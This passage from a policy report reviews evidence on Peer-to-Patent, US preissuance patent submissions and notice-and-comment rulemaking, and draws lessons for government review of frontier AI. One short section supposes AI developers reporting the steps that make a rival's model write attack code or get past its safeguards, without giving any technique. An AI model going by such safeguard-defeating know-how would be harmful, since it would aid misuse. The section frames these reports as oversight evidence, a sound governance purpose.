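Publication delay is a poor substitute for random assignment. An applicant who causes a delay by leaving out a form or a drawing may also write weaker claims or lack a lawyer, and so may do worse with or without public review. Mitra-Kahn and Kim adjusted for the applicant's size and the inventor's experience, among other things, but not for whether the applicant had a lawyer.

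Even a small problem of this kind would matter, because the method divides by four percentage points and so multiplies any error by 25. If careless applicants were 1.4 points less likely to win approval for every 100 days of delay, that alone would produce the whole 35-point effect. The link between delay and participation also barely passed the usual statistical test of strength, scoring 10.6 against a conventional minimum of 10.

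The estimates also cannot be right as averages for the whole pilot. Pilot applicants averaged 0.57 requests for continued examination. If taking part had added 1.5, they would have averaged about minus 0.9 without it. The same subtraction gives a negative number of search reports and an approval rate of 101 per cent without the pilot. The estimates could still hold for the smaller group of applicants who joined because of a delay, but only if that group was very different from the rest.

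In the published version of the study, *The unintended consequences of crowdsourcing prior art search*, Kim and Mitra-Kahn (2020) used a different instrument, based on American applicants being more likely than foreign ones to know about the pilot. They found no significant effect on approvals, so the draft's 35-point fall in approvals should not count as a finding. They again found more requests for continued examination, search reports, and references that examiners added after the first decision.

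They also found that later patents and applications cited the pilot applications substantially more often, whereas in the draft they had found no significant change. Mitra-Kahn and Kim had argued in the draft that if public review should not affect how often others cite an invention, the lack of an effect on citations was a sign that their instrument was working. By that reasoning, a large effect suggests that the new instrument is not working. Perhaps American inventions attract more citations anyway, or American applicants are quicker to reopen negotiations. The website may also have made the inventions better known.

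Estimates using two different instruments both showed extra work, which makes the finding more credible than either estimate would alone. The extra work may be real, but its size is uncertain because the finding depends entirely on the statistical correction. In the draft's uncorrected figures, pilot applications had slightly fewer requests for continued examination than ordinary ones (0.57 against 0.62) and slightly fewer search reports (1.93 against 2.04).

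### Whether more references made a difference

The draft also reports that, in a simple comparison within the pilot, each extra volunteer reference was associated with a chance of approval about three percentage points lower. The association was stronger for documents other than patents, at four points each, which fits the theory that volunteers help most where examiners' databases are weak. But volunteers may also find more prior art for applications that are weak to begin with, which would produce the same pattern.

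To deal with this, Mitra-Kahn and Kim used the size of each application's group of registered reviewers as an instrumental variable, assuming that the students' recruiting had not favoured weak applications. With this correction, the effect was no longer statistically significant, and they concluded that volunteers' references had not influenced approvals.

The corrected estimate was almost exactly the same as before, a fall of about three points per reference, but the margin of error roughly doubled. The result is now equally compatible with no effect and with a fall of six points per reference, so it does not show that the references were useless.

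### A larger comparison

Lampe compared the 520 pilot applications with about 338,000 others from the same years and technical classes. The pilot had no detectable effect on whether an application became a patent (coefficient -0.006, standard error 0.099). About 65 per cent of the applications in the comparison became patents, and the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of roughly five percentage points in that share to a rise of about four. Lampe did not correct for applicants having volunteered.

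A real but modest effect could easily fall within that range. Only 8 per cent of the first pilot's applications received useful prior art from volunteers that the examiner had missed. If half of those applications would otherwise have become patents, and the volunteers' documents stopped all of them, the overall approval rate would fall by four percentage points, too small a change for even Lampe's study to detect reliably.

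The studies therefore show that volunteers did not transform patent examination, but leave open whether they stopped a few bad patents. Stopping a few would make little difference to a patent office, but changing even one decision could matter a great deal in the review of frontier AI.

### Did volunteers broaden the search?

Lampe was mainly interested in local search bias, the tendency to look for answers in familiar and convenient places. For patent examiners, those places are mostly earlier patents in a narrow specialism. If volunteers helped examiners overcome this bias, patents from the pilot should cite more non-patent material and patents from less closely related fields.

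Pilot patents did list about 41 per cent more non-patent documents (a coefficient of 0.342 in a model that uses logarithms). The average patent in the sample listed 8.7 such documents, so the increase is about 3.5.

Some of these extra documents were probably the volunteers' own submissions. The data did not identify who supplied each document, so Lampe used the total as a stand-in for the examiner's choices and acknowledged this limitation. Volunteers in the first pilot submitted an average of 1.4 non-patent documents per application, and the USPTO added their submissions to the official record. If those documents also appeared in the lists that Lampe counted, they could explain about 40 per cent of the increase. The applicants may have added others. More information reached the file, but a longer list does not show that the examiner relied on it.

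The result about unusual patent references is better in one respect, because it covers only references that examiners added. Lampe first calculated how closely two technical classes were connected:

P = ½ (C_ij / C_i + C_ij / C_j)

Here C_ij is the number of times patents in class i cite patents in class j, C_i is the number of patents in class i, and C_j is the total number of citations to class j. A high value of P means the pairing is common. Lampe combined these values for all the examiner's references on a patent and subtracted the result from one, so a higher score meant a more unusual set of references.

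Pilot patents scored 0.061 higher, a small shift given the average score of 0.76 and standard deviation of 0.40. Part of the shift may come from the formula. Lampe adds up the values of P and divides by L(L − 1)/2, the number of possible pairs among the L examiner references. But Lampe describes P as comparing each reference with the patent under examination, which gives only L comparisons.

If Lampe calculated the score that way, a longer list of references would score as more unusual even when its references were just as ordinary. Three references with a P of 0.5 would score 0.5, and five would score 0.75. Mitra-Kahn and Kim report that examiners cited more references in pilot applications before their first decision, so this method would have raised the pilot patents' scores. Lampe adjusted for the total number of references on each patent, which may have removed some of this effect.

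Both results also exclude rejected applications, because Lampe had reference data only for granted patents. The analysis therefore misses any case in which a volunteer found a document so damaging that the applicant gave up. There is reasonable evidence that volunteers broadened the material in front of examiners, but weaker evidence that they corrected examiners' local search bias.

### What counts as a better decision

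Researchers can see whether the USPTO approved an application, but not whether it should have. A lower approval rate is an improvement only if the additional rejections are correct. If volunteers led examiners to reject some bad applications and helped them see that some good ones were new, the approval rate might not change even though the decisions improved.

Approval is also a crude measure because applicants can narrow their claims. Suppose someone applies for a patent on every method of sorting photographs by date, and a volunteer finds an old program that does this. The applicant might then receive a patent on one particular method. The public would be better off, but Mitra-Kahn and Kim's data and Lampe's would both show an approved patent, as they would if the claims had not been narrowed.

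Court rulings could provide a more independent check, but few patents reach court. Mitra-Kahn and Kim's sample contained about 146 approved pilot applications. If owners litigate or license about 5 per cent of patents, as Lemley estimated, only about seven of these would be litigated or licensed, far too few to compare with ordinary patents.

The extra work that Kim and Mitra-Kahn found is just as hard to interpret. It looks like waste if applicants and examiners spent more time reaching the same result. Kim and Mitra-Kahn suggest that public review may have given some applicants false confidence, so that they persisted after a final rejection, and that examiners may have searched harder because they knew the public was watching.

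A patent office might want a harder search. Better prior art could lead to more final rejections, and then to more requests for continued examination as applicants narrowed their claims. The extra requests would then be a sign that examiners were being more demanding. But if the claims came out the same, the office would have gone through more rounds of argument and gained at most more confidence in its decision.

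Researchers could help settle this by comparing the claims in each original application with those in the final patent, to see whether pilot applicants narrowed theirs more than other applicants did. The drafts that examiners wrote before reading the submissions would be even more useful, because they would show which rejections the volunteers' documents added or changed. Neither Mitra-Kahn and Kim nor Lampe examined these drafts or measured how much the claims narrowed.

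## Prior art submitted by competitors under patent law

Preissuance submissions have been open to anyone since 16 September 2012. The America Invents Act of 2011 created this permanent route in 35 U.S.C. 122(e), and the patent office's rule, 37 CFR 1.290, fills in the details. Unlike Peer-to-Patent, the route doesn't need the applicant's consent, a website or a team of students to find reviewers. Because nobody recruits contributors, most probably have their own reason to take part, often that they compete with the applicant.

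When Congress voted in 1999 to make most pending patent applications public, it also banned any "protest or other form of pre-issuance opposition" after publication unless the applicant agreed. Trzeciak (2013), in *Taboo, the Game*, traces the ban to fears that competitors would harass applicants and delay their patents. In Japan, where examiners had to rule on each opposition separately, oppositions could delay a patent by up to five years.

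From 2000, the US patent office accepted documents from outsiders for two months after an application was published, but contributors could not explain the documents or even highlight a passage. Trzeciak thinks few people submitted documents this way, though the office released no figures. The 2011 law allowed more time and required an explanation, but kept the ban on opposition.

### What a contributor may send and say

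*Preissuance Submissions By Third Parties* (Haines, Celsa and Brandenburg, 2024), a presentation by USPTO staff, sets out the current rules. Any person or company may contribute, except those who already have a duty to disclose what they know, such as the inventor and the applicant's lawyer. Contributors may send patents, published applications and other printed publications, even if these are not prior art. Trzeciak points out that a dictionary page, for example, could help show that a term in a claim is too vague. Confidential documents and private emails don't qualify, and a video qualifies only in written form, such as screenshots.

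A submission must arrive before the patent office allows the patent. It must also arrive within six months of the application's publication or before the examiner first rejects a claim, whichever deadline is later. In an example from Haines and colleagues, the office publishes an application on 18 June 2020 and first rejects a claim on 25 March 2021, so the last day for submissions is 24 March.

The contributor must also describe concisely why each document is relevant, using facts, not legal conclusions. Suppose a claim covers a mixture of chemicals A, B, C and D. A contributor may write that one publication describes a mixture of A, B, C and E, and that page 4 of another explains why D is a recognised equivalent of E. If the contributor adds that the claim is therefore unpatentable, the office discards the whole submission.

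Trzeciak compares this to the party game Taboo, in which players must get their teammates to guess a word without saying it. The distinction is narrow because the office accepts a chart that matches a document to a claim piece by piece, which is effectively an argument.

A contributor's first submission on an application is free if it lists three documents or fewer. Otherwise the fee is $180 for every ten documents, or $72 for a small entity. Whoever files the submission must sign it but need not name a client, so a company can stay anonymous by asking a law firm to file. The examiner must consider a valid submission in the same way as information from the applicant, but does not have to comment on it, and the contributor has no right to reply.

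British and European law require outsiders who comment on a patent application to give their reasons, while American submissions must leave such argument out. In Britain, anyone may send written observations on whether an invention is patentable, and the office must consider them, according to Crouch (2022), in *Getting the Public Involved*. Article 115 of the European Patent Convention gives any third party a similar right once the European Patent Office has published an application. The European office charges no fee and accepts anonymous observations.

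### How many submissions arrive

Published counts of the American submissions conflict. In late 2018, IPWatchdog's *MIT Prior Art Archive* reported only 1,584 since the start of fiscal year 2012. The yearly number supposedly peaked at 329 in 2016, then fell to 266 in 2017 and 141 in fiscal 2018. A reader objected that the patent office's published numbers were much higher. Gene Quinn, who wrote the article, replied that the office had supplied the figures by email.

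Kapelner, Palmer and Sheldon's *An Assessment of the Impact of Pre-Issuance Submissions* (2013), a USPTO-sponsored student project, counted 1,204 submissions by 25 October 2013. First-year participation was four to five times what the office had expected. Patent Planet's *USPTO* (2014) put the total at 1,414 by January 2014. In *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2023), the digital rights group cited the office's statistics for a figure of 2,116 in the first two years.

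IPWatchdog's total implies only 848 submissions before 2016. Excluding submissions that broke the rules would not explain the gap, because about 1,600 valid ones arrived in the first two years.

More recent official figures are forecasts, which the USPTO has to prepare when it seeks permission to keep collecting information from the public. It predicted 860 submissions a year in *Third-Party Submissions and Protests* (2021) and 1,017 in *Third-Party Submissions and Protests* (2024). The later forecast is close to the early pace. The USPTO received about 457,500 new applications in fiscal 2022, so this would be about one submission for every 450 applications.

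As an independent check, Crouch found that about 0.14 per cent of a set of recently issued patents had a third-party submission on file. If a quarter of submissions break the rules and never reach the file, the expected rate falls from 0.22 to about 0.17 per cent, reasonably close to Crouch's figure. IPWatchdog's figures would give only 0.05 per cent, even in the peak year.

Even one submission per 450 applications is far above the normal British rate in computing, which the UK office put at fewer than one per 50,000. Letting contributors argue does not seem to be enough to get them to submit.

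### How often examiners use what they receive

About a quarter of submissions to the US patent office never reach an examiner. Kapelner and colleagues found that the office had rejected 327 of the first 1,204 (27 per cent) as improper. Harness IP's *Preissuance Submissions* reports a rejection rate of about 25 per cent for 1,382 submissions, and EFF's figures imply 24 per cent. Some contributors missed the deadline, left out a required part or did not pay the fee.

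The most common problem, found in a third of the rejected submissions, was the description of relevance. In roughly 40 cases the office objected because the contributor had argued about patentability or used legal terms, and it discarded the evidence along with the description. Professionals at one company told Kapelner and colleagues that examiners should ignore the offending sentence instead. According to USPTO's *Third-Party Preissuance Submissions*, the office later expanded the space for each description from 250 to 1,000 characters and offered to email contributors about whether their submission was valid. A contributor who learns of a mistake in time can correct it and resubmit.

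By October 2013, examiners had issued decisions on 253 applications with third-party submissions and had used the submissions in 35 of them, or 14 per cent. The rate in the first Peer-to-Patent pilot was 16 per cent, so the permanent route did nearly as well without recruiters or a discussion site.

Harness IP reports that examiners relied on 12.5 per cent of valid submissions, while EFF reports that they relied on 12.96 per cent of submitted references. These may be the same statistic, described differently. Whether it counts submissions or references matters because a valid submission contained about three references on average. Reading it as a share of submissions is safer because Kapelner and colleagues found a similar rate by counting applications.

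In a USPTO survey of 93 examiners that Kapelner and colleagues analysed, 52 per cent said the submission was useful to a moderate or great extent, and 13 per cent said it was no use at all. This counts against Harness IP's view that the low rate was a sign that examiners were ignoring submissions. The descriptions, which were meant to be concise but in one case ran to 37 pages, saved time for 47 per cent of the examiners and added time for 26 per cent.

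Documents other than patents made up 31 per cent of the references in valid submissions, compared with about half of the Peer-to-Patent references that Loiselle and colleagues counted. The permanent route therefore brings in a higher share of patents, which examiners are already good at finding. The published figures do not show how many of the documents were new to the examiner, so we don't know how useful the submissions are to examiners.

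Sorting the submissions takes fairly little staff time. The USPTO estimates that staff need 30 minutes to process each one, and about two-thirds of the examiners in the survey spent an hour or less considering theirs. At those rates, staff would spend about 50 hours processing every 100 submissions, and examiners would spend perhaps 75 hours considering the 75 that are valid. If examiners use 13 per cent of those 75, the office spends about 13 hours for each submission it uses.

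Evidence about final outcomes is weaker. A law firm's note on Mondaq, a legal news site, cites an unnamed analysis in which about 40 per cent of submissions led competitors to narrow or abandon their applications. The share rose to 65 per cent when the contributor included a chart matching the document to the claims. But the note does not compare these applications with similar ones that had no submission, and applicants often narrow their claims anyway. If examiners relied on only about 13 per cent of submissions, something else probably explains most of the 40 per cent. Contributors may also draw up a chart only when they have a strong document.

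### Why a rival might keep its best evidence

A company whose product may infringe a competitor's future patent has good reason to look for prior art. The USPTO estimates that a submission takes ten hours to prepare, which would cost $4,470 at its assumed lawyer's rate of $447 an hour. Patent litigation often costs millions, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2021) recommends submissions as a cheap alternative.

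A competitor who submits a document risks having the examiner consider it and allow the patent anyway. Courts presume that an issued patent is valid and that the examiner properly considered everything on file. EFF cites a 2018 ruling, Stone Basket Innovations v. Cook Medical, to argue that this presumption applies even to documents the examiner ignored. It advises competitors to save the document for court or for inter partes review, in which the patent office reconsiders a patent it has already granted. USPTO leaders have complained that the public relies too much on inter partes review, according to Law360's *How To Increase 3rd-Party Preissuance Patent Submissions*.

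Patent lawyers call the risk "gold plating", and Trzeciak thinks they exaggerate it. In Sciele Pharma v. Lupin (2012), a federal appeals court held that a challenger faces the same legal burden whether or not the patent office has considered the evidence, though the burden may be harder to meet in practice if it has. In Sciele, two documents the office had already considered were still enough to raise a substantial question about the patent's validity.

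A simple calculation shows how much this risk could matter. Suppose a rival's document would defeat the patent in court 46 per cent of the time, the share of patents that courts struck down in the data Lemley used. Suppose also that an examiner has a 13 per cent chance of blocking the patent because of it. If the examiner allows the patent and the rival's chance in court becomes q, the overall chance of success after submitting is:

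0.13 + 0.87q

This exceeds 46 per cent if q is above about 38 per cent, so submitting makes sense if gold plating lowers the rival's chance of winning in court by less than eight percentage points. For a document that would win 80 per cent of the time, submitting makes sense only if the reduction is no more than three points. A company that doubts the examiner will therefore be most reluctant to send its strongest evidence.

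The calculation leaves out the cost of going to court, which favours submitting early, and the possibility that the owner never enforces the patent, which favours doing nothing. The result also depends heavily on how likely the examiner is to block the patent. If that chance were 50 per cent, the rival with the stronger document could accept a fall in its chance of winning in court from 80 to 60 per cent. Trzeciak wants Congress to let contributors argue their case largely because companies would submit more if they thought examiners would recognise a document's full strength.

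IPWatchdog gives another reason why competitors withhold prior art. Lawyers for large companies routinely advise against submitting it because the applicant can respond by narrowing the claims, leaving a patent that is harder to challenge. The competitor often can't respond to the new claims because the submission deadline may have passed by then. The narrower patent may benefit the public, but it is a nuisance for the competitor who paid for the search.

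Other companies benefit from that search without paying for it. Suppose a bad patent would cost each of five companies $3,000. Blocking it would save them $15,000 in total, but no single company would spend $4,470 to save itself $3,000. The incentive works best when one company expects to bear most of the harm.

Some people contribute for reasons other than competition. According to Trzeciak, only three active reviewers in Peer-to-Patent described their interest as competitive, while 117 called it professional. The most prolific reviewer, a software developer at IBM, made 124 contributions on 82 applications, about a fifth of all the prior art in the first pilot. However, IBM was also one of the pilot's sponsors.

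### When a contributor's motives matter less

A competitor's motives affect which documents it submits, but not what those documents contain or when they were published. IPWatchdog retells a story that Andrei Iancu told as director of the USPTO, about a Danish inventor who raised a sunken freighter with 27 million polystyrene balls. The Dutch patent office supposedly refused him a patent because Donald Duck had raised a yacht with ping-pong balls in a 1949 comic. An examiner could check the comic and its date in minutes, no matter who submitted it.

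Evidence from a self-interested contributor is useful when an agency can easily check it without trusting the contributor, and more useful when it can settle the question by itself. A single earlier publication that describes the whole invention defeats a patent claim, whatever else the contributor has left out. When prior art only makes an invention look obvious, examiners have to use more judgement, and a selective account can mislead them.

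Some AI developers' reports about rivals' models would meet this condition. If a developer reported the exact steps that make a competitor's released model write attack code, CAISI could repeat them 20 times on the same version of the model and run the resulting code on an isolated computer. CAISI would not need to trust the developer, and the check might take an afternoon.

Reports about biological weapons would be harder to check. An agency could easily get a model to repeat its instructions, but it might need a specialist or a laboratory to find out whether they would work. Claims about a rival's training data, internal security or unreported accidents would be harder still to check, because the rival holds the relevant records and need not show them to CAISI.

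Even accurate reports could mislead, because developers would choose which failures to report. Testers can find failures in any model, so a developer could send ten real examples from a competitor's model even if its own model is no better. A single failure also rarely settles whether a model is too dangerous to release. The agency could expose one-sided reports by running the same test on other leading models, including the sender's, but this would multiply its work.

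AI developers would have less reason than patent rivals to save evidence for later. A government test creates no legal presumption that a model is safe, so there is little risk that submitting evidence that fails to persuade reviewers would strengthen a competitor's position. But developers may still hesitate to report a method that defeats a competitor's safeguards, because it may also work on their own models and reporting it could reveal how they conduct their tests.

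Free-riding might also be less of a problem, because only a few companies build frontier models and each could gain a lot from a rival's setback. But delaying a rival's launch by a week could be worth far more than a report costs to prepare, so a $180 fee would not deter companies from filing reports just to cause delay.

The patent office can let contributors stay anonymous by submitting through a law firm, because an examiner can judge a publication without knowing who sent it. An AI agency could also accept anonymous reports of tests it can repeat. For a claim it can't check, it would need to know who made it, how they knew and what they stood to gain.

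## Notice-and-comment rulemaking and the duty to respond

Patent examiners must consider the documents outsiders send them but need not reply. By contrast, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US agencies to ask for public comment on proposed rules, and courts expect the agencies to answer serious objections in writing. These comments address general rules, so the nearest equivalent in AI would be public comment on a test method or a risk threshold, not on a particular model.

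The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Federal agencies publish about 3,700 proposed rules a year, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Under a court doctrine dating from 1973, the agency must also disclose the scientific data behind its proposal. Anyone may then send written comments. The Act sets no minimum comment period, but most agencies allow 30 to 60 days, according to CASSE's *Eliminating Public Comments*.

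The agency then decides whether to keep, change or drop the proposal. If it goes ahead, it publishes the final rule with a statement of its reasons, generally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*. A change that nobody could have foreseen from the notice may require another round of comments, because courts can strike down a final rule that is not a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. People harmed by the rule can challenge it in court, and judges can set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency did not reason properly.

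### What happens when an agency ignores a comment

The Act requires agencies to consider comments but does not expressly require them to reply. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces how the courts added that requirement. From the 1970s, judges treated an unanswered objection as a sign of poor reasoning. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court described responding to "significant comments" as a step the Act itself requires.

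Courts commonly call a comment significant if it is relevant and would require changing the rule if the agency accepted it. Agencies can ignore comments that are obscure, speculative, or buried in a long document. If an agency ignores a significant comment, a court may throw out the rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission lost its rule on share repurchases partly because it had failed to respond to comments (Cooley, 2024).

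Judges sometimes disagree about which comments an agency must answer. Levin describes two appeals over a Treasury rule on tax deductions for landowners who permanently give up the right to develop their land. The New York Land Conservancy had warned that a provision on dividing the proceeds of any later sale might discourage donors. One appeals court held that the Treasury's reply was too brief, but another held that the comment needed no reply because it never explained how the provision would discourage donors. Contributors who want an answer therefore have to explain how a provision would cause the problem they predict.

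The 2024 Supreme Court case *Ohio v. EPA* shows how much can depend on one technical objection. The Clean Air Act requires states to limit pollution that drifts into other states. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it would reject 23 states' plans and proposed a single federal plan to replace them. Lower courts then put 12 of the rejections on hold, according to Stoel Rives' *Ohio v. EPA*, so the federal plan applied to only about half the states it was meant to cover.

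Industry commenters had objected that a plan covering fewer states might no longer be cost-effective. The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend the plan while the case continued, because the EPA had probably not given this objection a reasoned answer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, replied that only one comment in a huge file had raised the point, and ambiguously at best. She also thought the alleged error had probably not affected the EPA's decision.

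The case shows that one comment can stop a rule, but not that the comment was correct, because the Court did not recalculate the costs and the EPA did not concede a mistake. The case would show that a comment had corrected the agency only if the EPA had accepted the objection, redone its analysis and issued different requirements as a result.

The duty to respond also slows agencies down. Levin cites the argument that well-funded groups can flood an agency with comments for strategic advantage, and notes that judges may not understand the technical subject well enough to tell a serious omission from a trivial one. But he thinks the duty is more efficient than a bill the House of Representatives passed in 2011, which would have made agencies work through a fixed checklist for every rule. The checklist would have included some issues that nobody cared about, whereas comments show an agency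 which issues people actually dispute.

### Why AI testing falls outside the procedure

The Act has broad exemptions. The rulemaking section in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* does not apply to military or foreign affairs functions, or to agency management, personnel, public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. The government's *Reg Map* also lists interpretive rules, general statements of policy and rules about an agency's own procedures as exempt. Much of what people call guidance falls into these last groups. An agency can also skip notice and comment for "good cause", for instance when a rule is urgent.

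CAISI's voluntary tests probably don't need an exemption, because they are not rulemaking. They concern particular models, and the findings impose no legal duties. If CAISI published a recommended test method that developers were free to ignore, the method would probably count as guidance.

The classified framework under Executive Order 14409 is even less likely to require notice and comment. It is also voluntary, and the government would have a strong argument that it involves a military function, because the director of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, decides which models it covers. Notice and comment would also be hard to reconcile with a secret benchmark, since the agency would normally have to publish the data behind its proposal.

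To issue a binding rule requiring developers to submit their models, the agency would normally have to propose it publicly and answer significant comments, unless it could rely on the military exemption or show good cause.

An agency can still ask for comments when an exemption applies, and the Center for Effective Government notes that agencies often waive the exemptions. CAISI could therefore invite comments on a draft test method, but if it ignored an objection, the contributor would probably have no case in court.

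### Where the comments go

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received 30.6 million of them. About 25 million, or roughly 59 per cent of the whole collection, concerned a single 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. The National Institutes of Health received only 18 comments in the whole period.

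Most rules draw few comments. Sunlight Foundation's *Most regulations get little attention* (2012) found that 89 per cent of the regulations that drew any comments that year drew 100 or fewer, and only 102 proposals drew 1,000 or more. Recent totals are just as lopsided, even though online campaigns have since become easier to run.

Reported comment totals can also be wrong. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* explains that most readers misinterpret the count displayed on Regulations.gov, the main federal website for comments. News outlets reported half a million comments on one proposal, but there were probably not that many.

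Commenters' attention is uneven within rules too. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, divided EPA rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to report emissions. They found comments on only 684 of 12,243 proposed obligations, or 5.6 per cent. Five or more commenters addressed just 168.

Large numbers of comments do not necessarily provide much information. In a mass comment campaign, an organisation writes a text and its supporters submit it, sometimes with small changes. The GW Regulatory Studies Center lists the sponsors of 691 campaigns. Environmental groups ran 411 of them, and agriculture, energy and other industries ran 198. The average campaign comment was 223 words.

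In *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), Steven Balla and co-authors compared more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns on EPA rules from 2012 to 2016 with the agency's responses and the content of its rules. The campaigns drew a limited procedural response, such as a mention in the agency's reply, but no substantive one.

If a comment's purpose is to tell the agency something new, this is reasonable, since further copies of a letter add nothing to the first. Software can also group near-identical comments, as Spangher and colleagues did, so an official may need to read only one from each group. The number of comments is therefore a poor guide to how long they take to review, since a thousand different technical reports would take far longer than a million copies of one letter.

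There is a case for giving campaigns more weight. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that people who borrow a group's wording still express their own views, just as companies do when they pay professionals to draft comments. Public preferences are relevant when a rule depends on a value judgement, such as how much risk is acceptable. They also have political uses. In 2015 the head of the EPA defended a water pollution rule before a Senate committee by citing public comments, about 87 per cent of which were supportive, according to E&E News' *Inside the oil industry's efforts to sway regulatory comment periods*. About 90 per cent of the comments on that rule came from campaigns.

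A campaign about AI could show an agency that many people want a stricter limit on cyber risk, but not whether a particular model exceeds that limit.

### What comments change

Officials generally believe comments make a difference. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West et al., 2021) cites a GAO survey in which 49 of 52 agency offices said comments had led to at least some substantive changes in final rules. But officials have an obvious reason to give that answer, and "some" could mean very little.

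Researchers have tried to check by comparing proposed rules with final ones. Marissa Golden's 1998 study used content analysis, a systematic coding of what the documents contain, to trace who influenced each rule. By Wagner and colleagues' account, comments led to changes in eight of ten rules, but only one change went to the heart of the policy. (They elsewhere give the number of rules as 11.)

*Formal procedures, informal processes, accountability and responsiveness in bureaucratic policy making* (West, 2004) studied 42 rules. Wagner and colleagues report that West chose the rules at random from the Federal Register and relied on interviews with officials who had helped write them. Agencies avoided fundamental changes because they had already put so much work into the proposal, and because a big change could mean another comment period. West concluded that officials can learn from comments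 what affected groups want, but that comments matter more as a signal that a conflict needs settling.

Both studies suggest distinguishing technical corrections, which alter a deadline, measurement or definition, from changes of direction, which alter the rule's aim or abandon its approach. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* examined 708 issues from 12 rules, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million. It concluded that agencies respond to comments in more complex ways than critics suggest, but that the process falls far short of giving the public a significant democratic say.

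Wagner and colleagues followed 125 rules from the early 1980s to 2009, covering chemical testing at the EPA, workplace standards at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, and broadcasting at the FCC. Agencies rejected most of the changes commenters asked for, except in workplace safety rules. The EPA often refused even when every commenter was from industry and nobody opposed the request. Agencies usually explained their refusals at length, which suggests that they had considered the comments, though they may also have done so for legal protection.

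Three recent studies use much more data. Alexander Love's 2026 study, which Fan and Yao summarise, tracked changes in the binding text of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the time that agencies cited a comment, they did not change the text in response. Being cited in a final rule therefore does not show that a comment had any effect.

Fan and Yao matched 70,075 comments to the obligations in EPA rules from 2010 to 2022. The EPA revised 69.0 per cent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5 per cent of the rest. The comments may have influenced the EPA, or rules that attract many comments may change more in general. Within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were about 1.5 times as high for heavily discussed obligations as for the others, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so there may have been no effect.

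The EPA also made most of its revisions to obligations that no comment mentioned. Fan and Yao's percentages imply that it revised about 6,300 obligations, while commenters addressed only 684. Even if the EPA revised all 684, they would make up only about 11% of the revisions. Other causes, such as White House review or the agency's own reconsideration, may explain many of the rest.

But Fan and Yao's method probably misses some of the best comments. More than half of the EPA comments in their full collection consisted only of an attachment, which is how many organisations send detailed submissions. Fan and Yao recovered the text of only 1,634 attachments for the analysis. A comment can also affect obligations that it never mentions. If a chemist shows that the EPA has overestimated a pollutant's toxicity, the agency may have to revise every limit that depends on that estimate.

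When the EPA did revise heavily discussed obligations, the changes usually had practical consequences. Fan and Yao read 116 of these obligations and judged that the final version would require a company to behave differently in 100 cases. They judged the edits only cosmetic in 15 cases, and one obligation was unchanged. Most of the 100 changes need not have been changes of direction, since a new reporting deadline would also alter what a company has to do.

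Spangher and colleagues used software to look for commenters' wording in final rules. When an agency modified a provision, it directly used wording from 10.8 per cent of the matching comments and paraphrased another 11.8 per cent. For newly added provisions, the figures were 26 and 32 per cent. Human reviewers checked a sample of the cases that the software had labelled as direct borrowing and confirmed 80 per cent of them.

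These percentages cover only provisions that changed, and agencies kept about half of the proposed provisions as they were, so the percentages don't measure the success rate of an average comment. The software also paired comments with final provisions on similar subjects, which made comments that resembled the final text more likely to enter the comparison. The results are still good evidence that agencies sometimes use the comments they receive. When an agency said it agreed with a comment, the comment's wording reached the rule 74 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent when the agency disagreed.

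Estimates of how much a rule changes also depend on the method. Spangher and colleagues found that 57 per cent of proposed provisions survived, while the title of a 2026 article by Andrew Leahey puts the figure for obligations at one-third. In Fan and Yao's data, the share of obligations counted as substantially modified rises from 27.4 to 61.8 per cent if the researcher looks for each one only in the same numbered section. The EPA often renumbers sections, so the higher figure includes many obligations that had only moved.

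### Expertise and the quality of comments

The quality of a comment seems to matter regardless of who sends it. In *Rethinking Regulatory Democracy*, Cuéllar (2004) examined how agencies treat comments from lay people and from more expert participants. He used a five-question checklist to score the sophistication of a hand-coded sample of comments. According to the paper's abstract, sophisticated comments had a different chance of success even after he controlled for differences between the people and organisations that wrote them. Lay commenters raised concerns that were relevant to the agency's legal duties, including some that interest groups had left out.

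Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, similarly found that the Securities and Exchange Commission responded more to higher-quality comments from members of Congress on its proposals between 2010 and 2022, but no more to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to other members. Kinnard measured responsiveness by whether the final rule cited the comment, though Love's evidence suggests that cited comments often lead to no change in the text.

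Useful comments are not rare. After grouping near-duplicates, Spangher and colleagues classified about 30 per cent of comments as technical, including nearly one in ten comments from individuals. A technical comment can still repeat what the agency already knows, so this figure doesn't measure how many comments were useful. Writing a good comment also takes time and often money, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) reviews research finding that businesses have disproportionate influence.

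Cuéllar's results suggest that a well-designed form could help people who have relevant knowledge but no experience of writing to agencies. A network engineer may know that a proposed cyber test leaves out a common type of attack, yet send only a general complaint. A form with fields for the flaw in the test, the evidence for it and a proposed replacement would turn the complaint into something an official could use.

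### Decisions made before the notice

Critics argue that comments arrive too late to influence the main decisions. By the time an agency publishes a proposal, it may have spent years on analysis and on getting other officials to agree. Donald Elliott, a law professor and former EPA official, compared the process to kabuki theatre, a performance of decisions that officials have made elsewhere. Wagner and colleagues cite earlier research on a set of EPA air pollution rules, which found that industry had contacted the agency an average of 84 times per rule before the agency published its proposal.

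Defenders reply that agencies write better proposals because they expect comments and lawsuits. The American Bar Association's administrative law section argued in a 2011 letter that Levin quotes that agencies prepare for the important issues in advance because interested parties will raise them. An EPA engineer who expects the cement industry to attack a cost estimate has a good reason to check it before publication. On this view, a proposal that hardly changes after public comment may be one that the agency prepared well.

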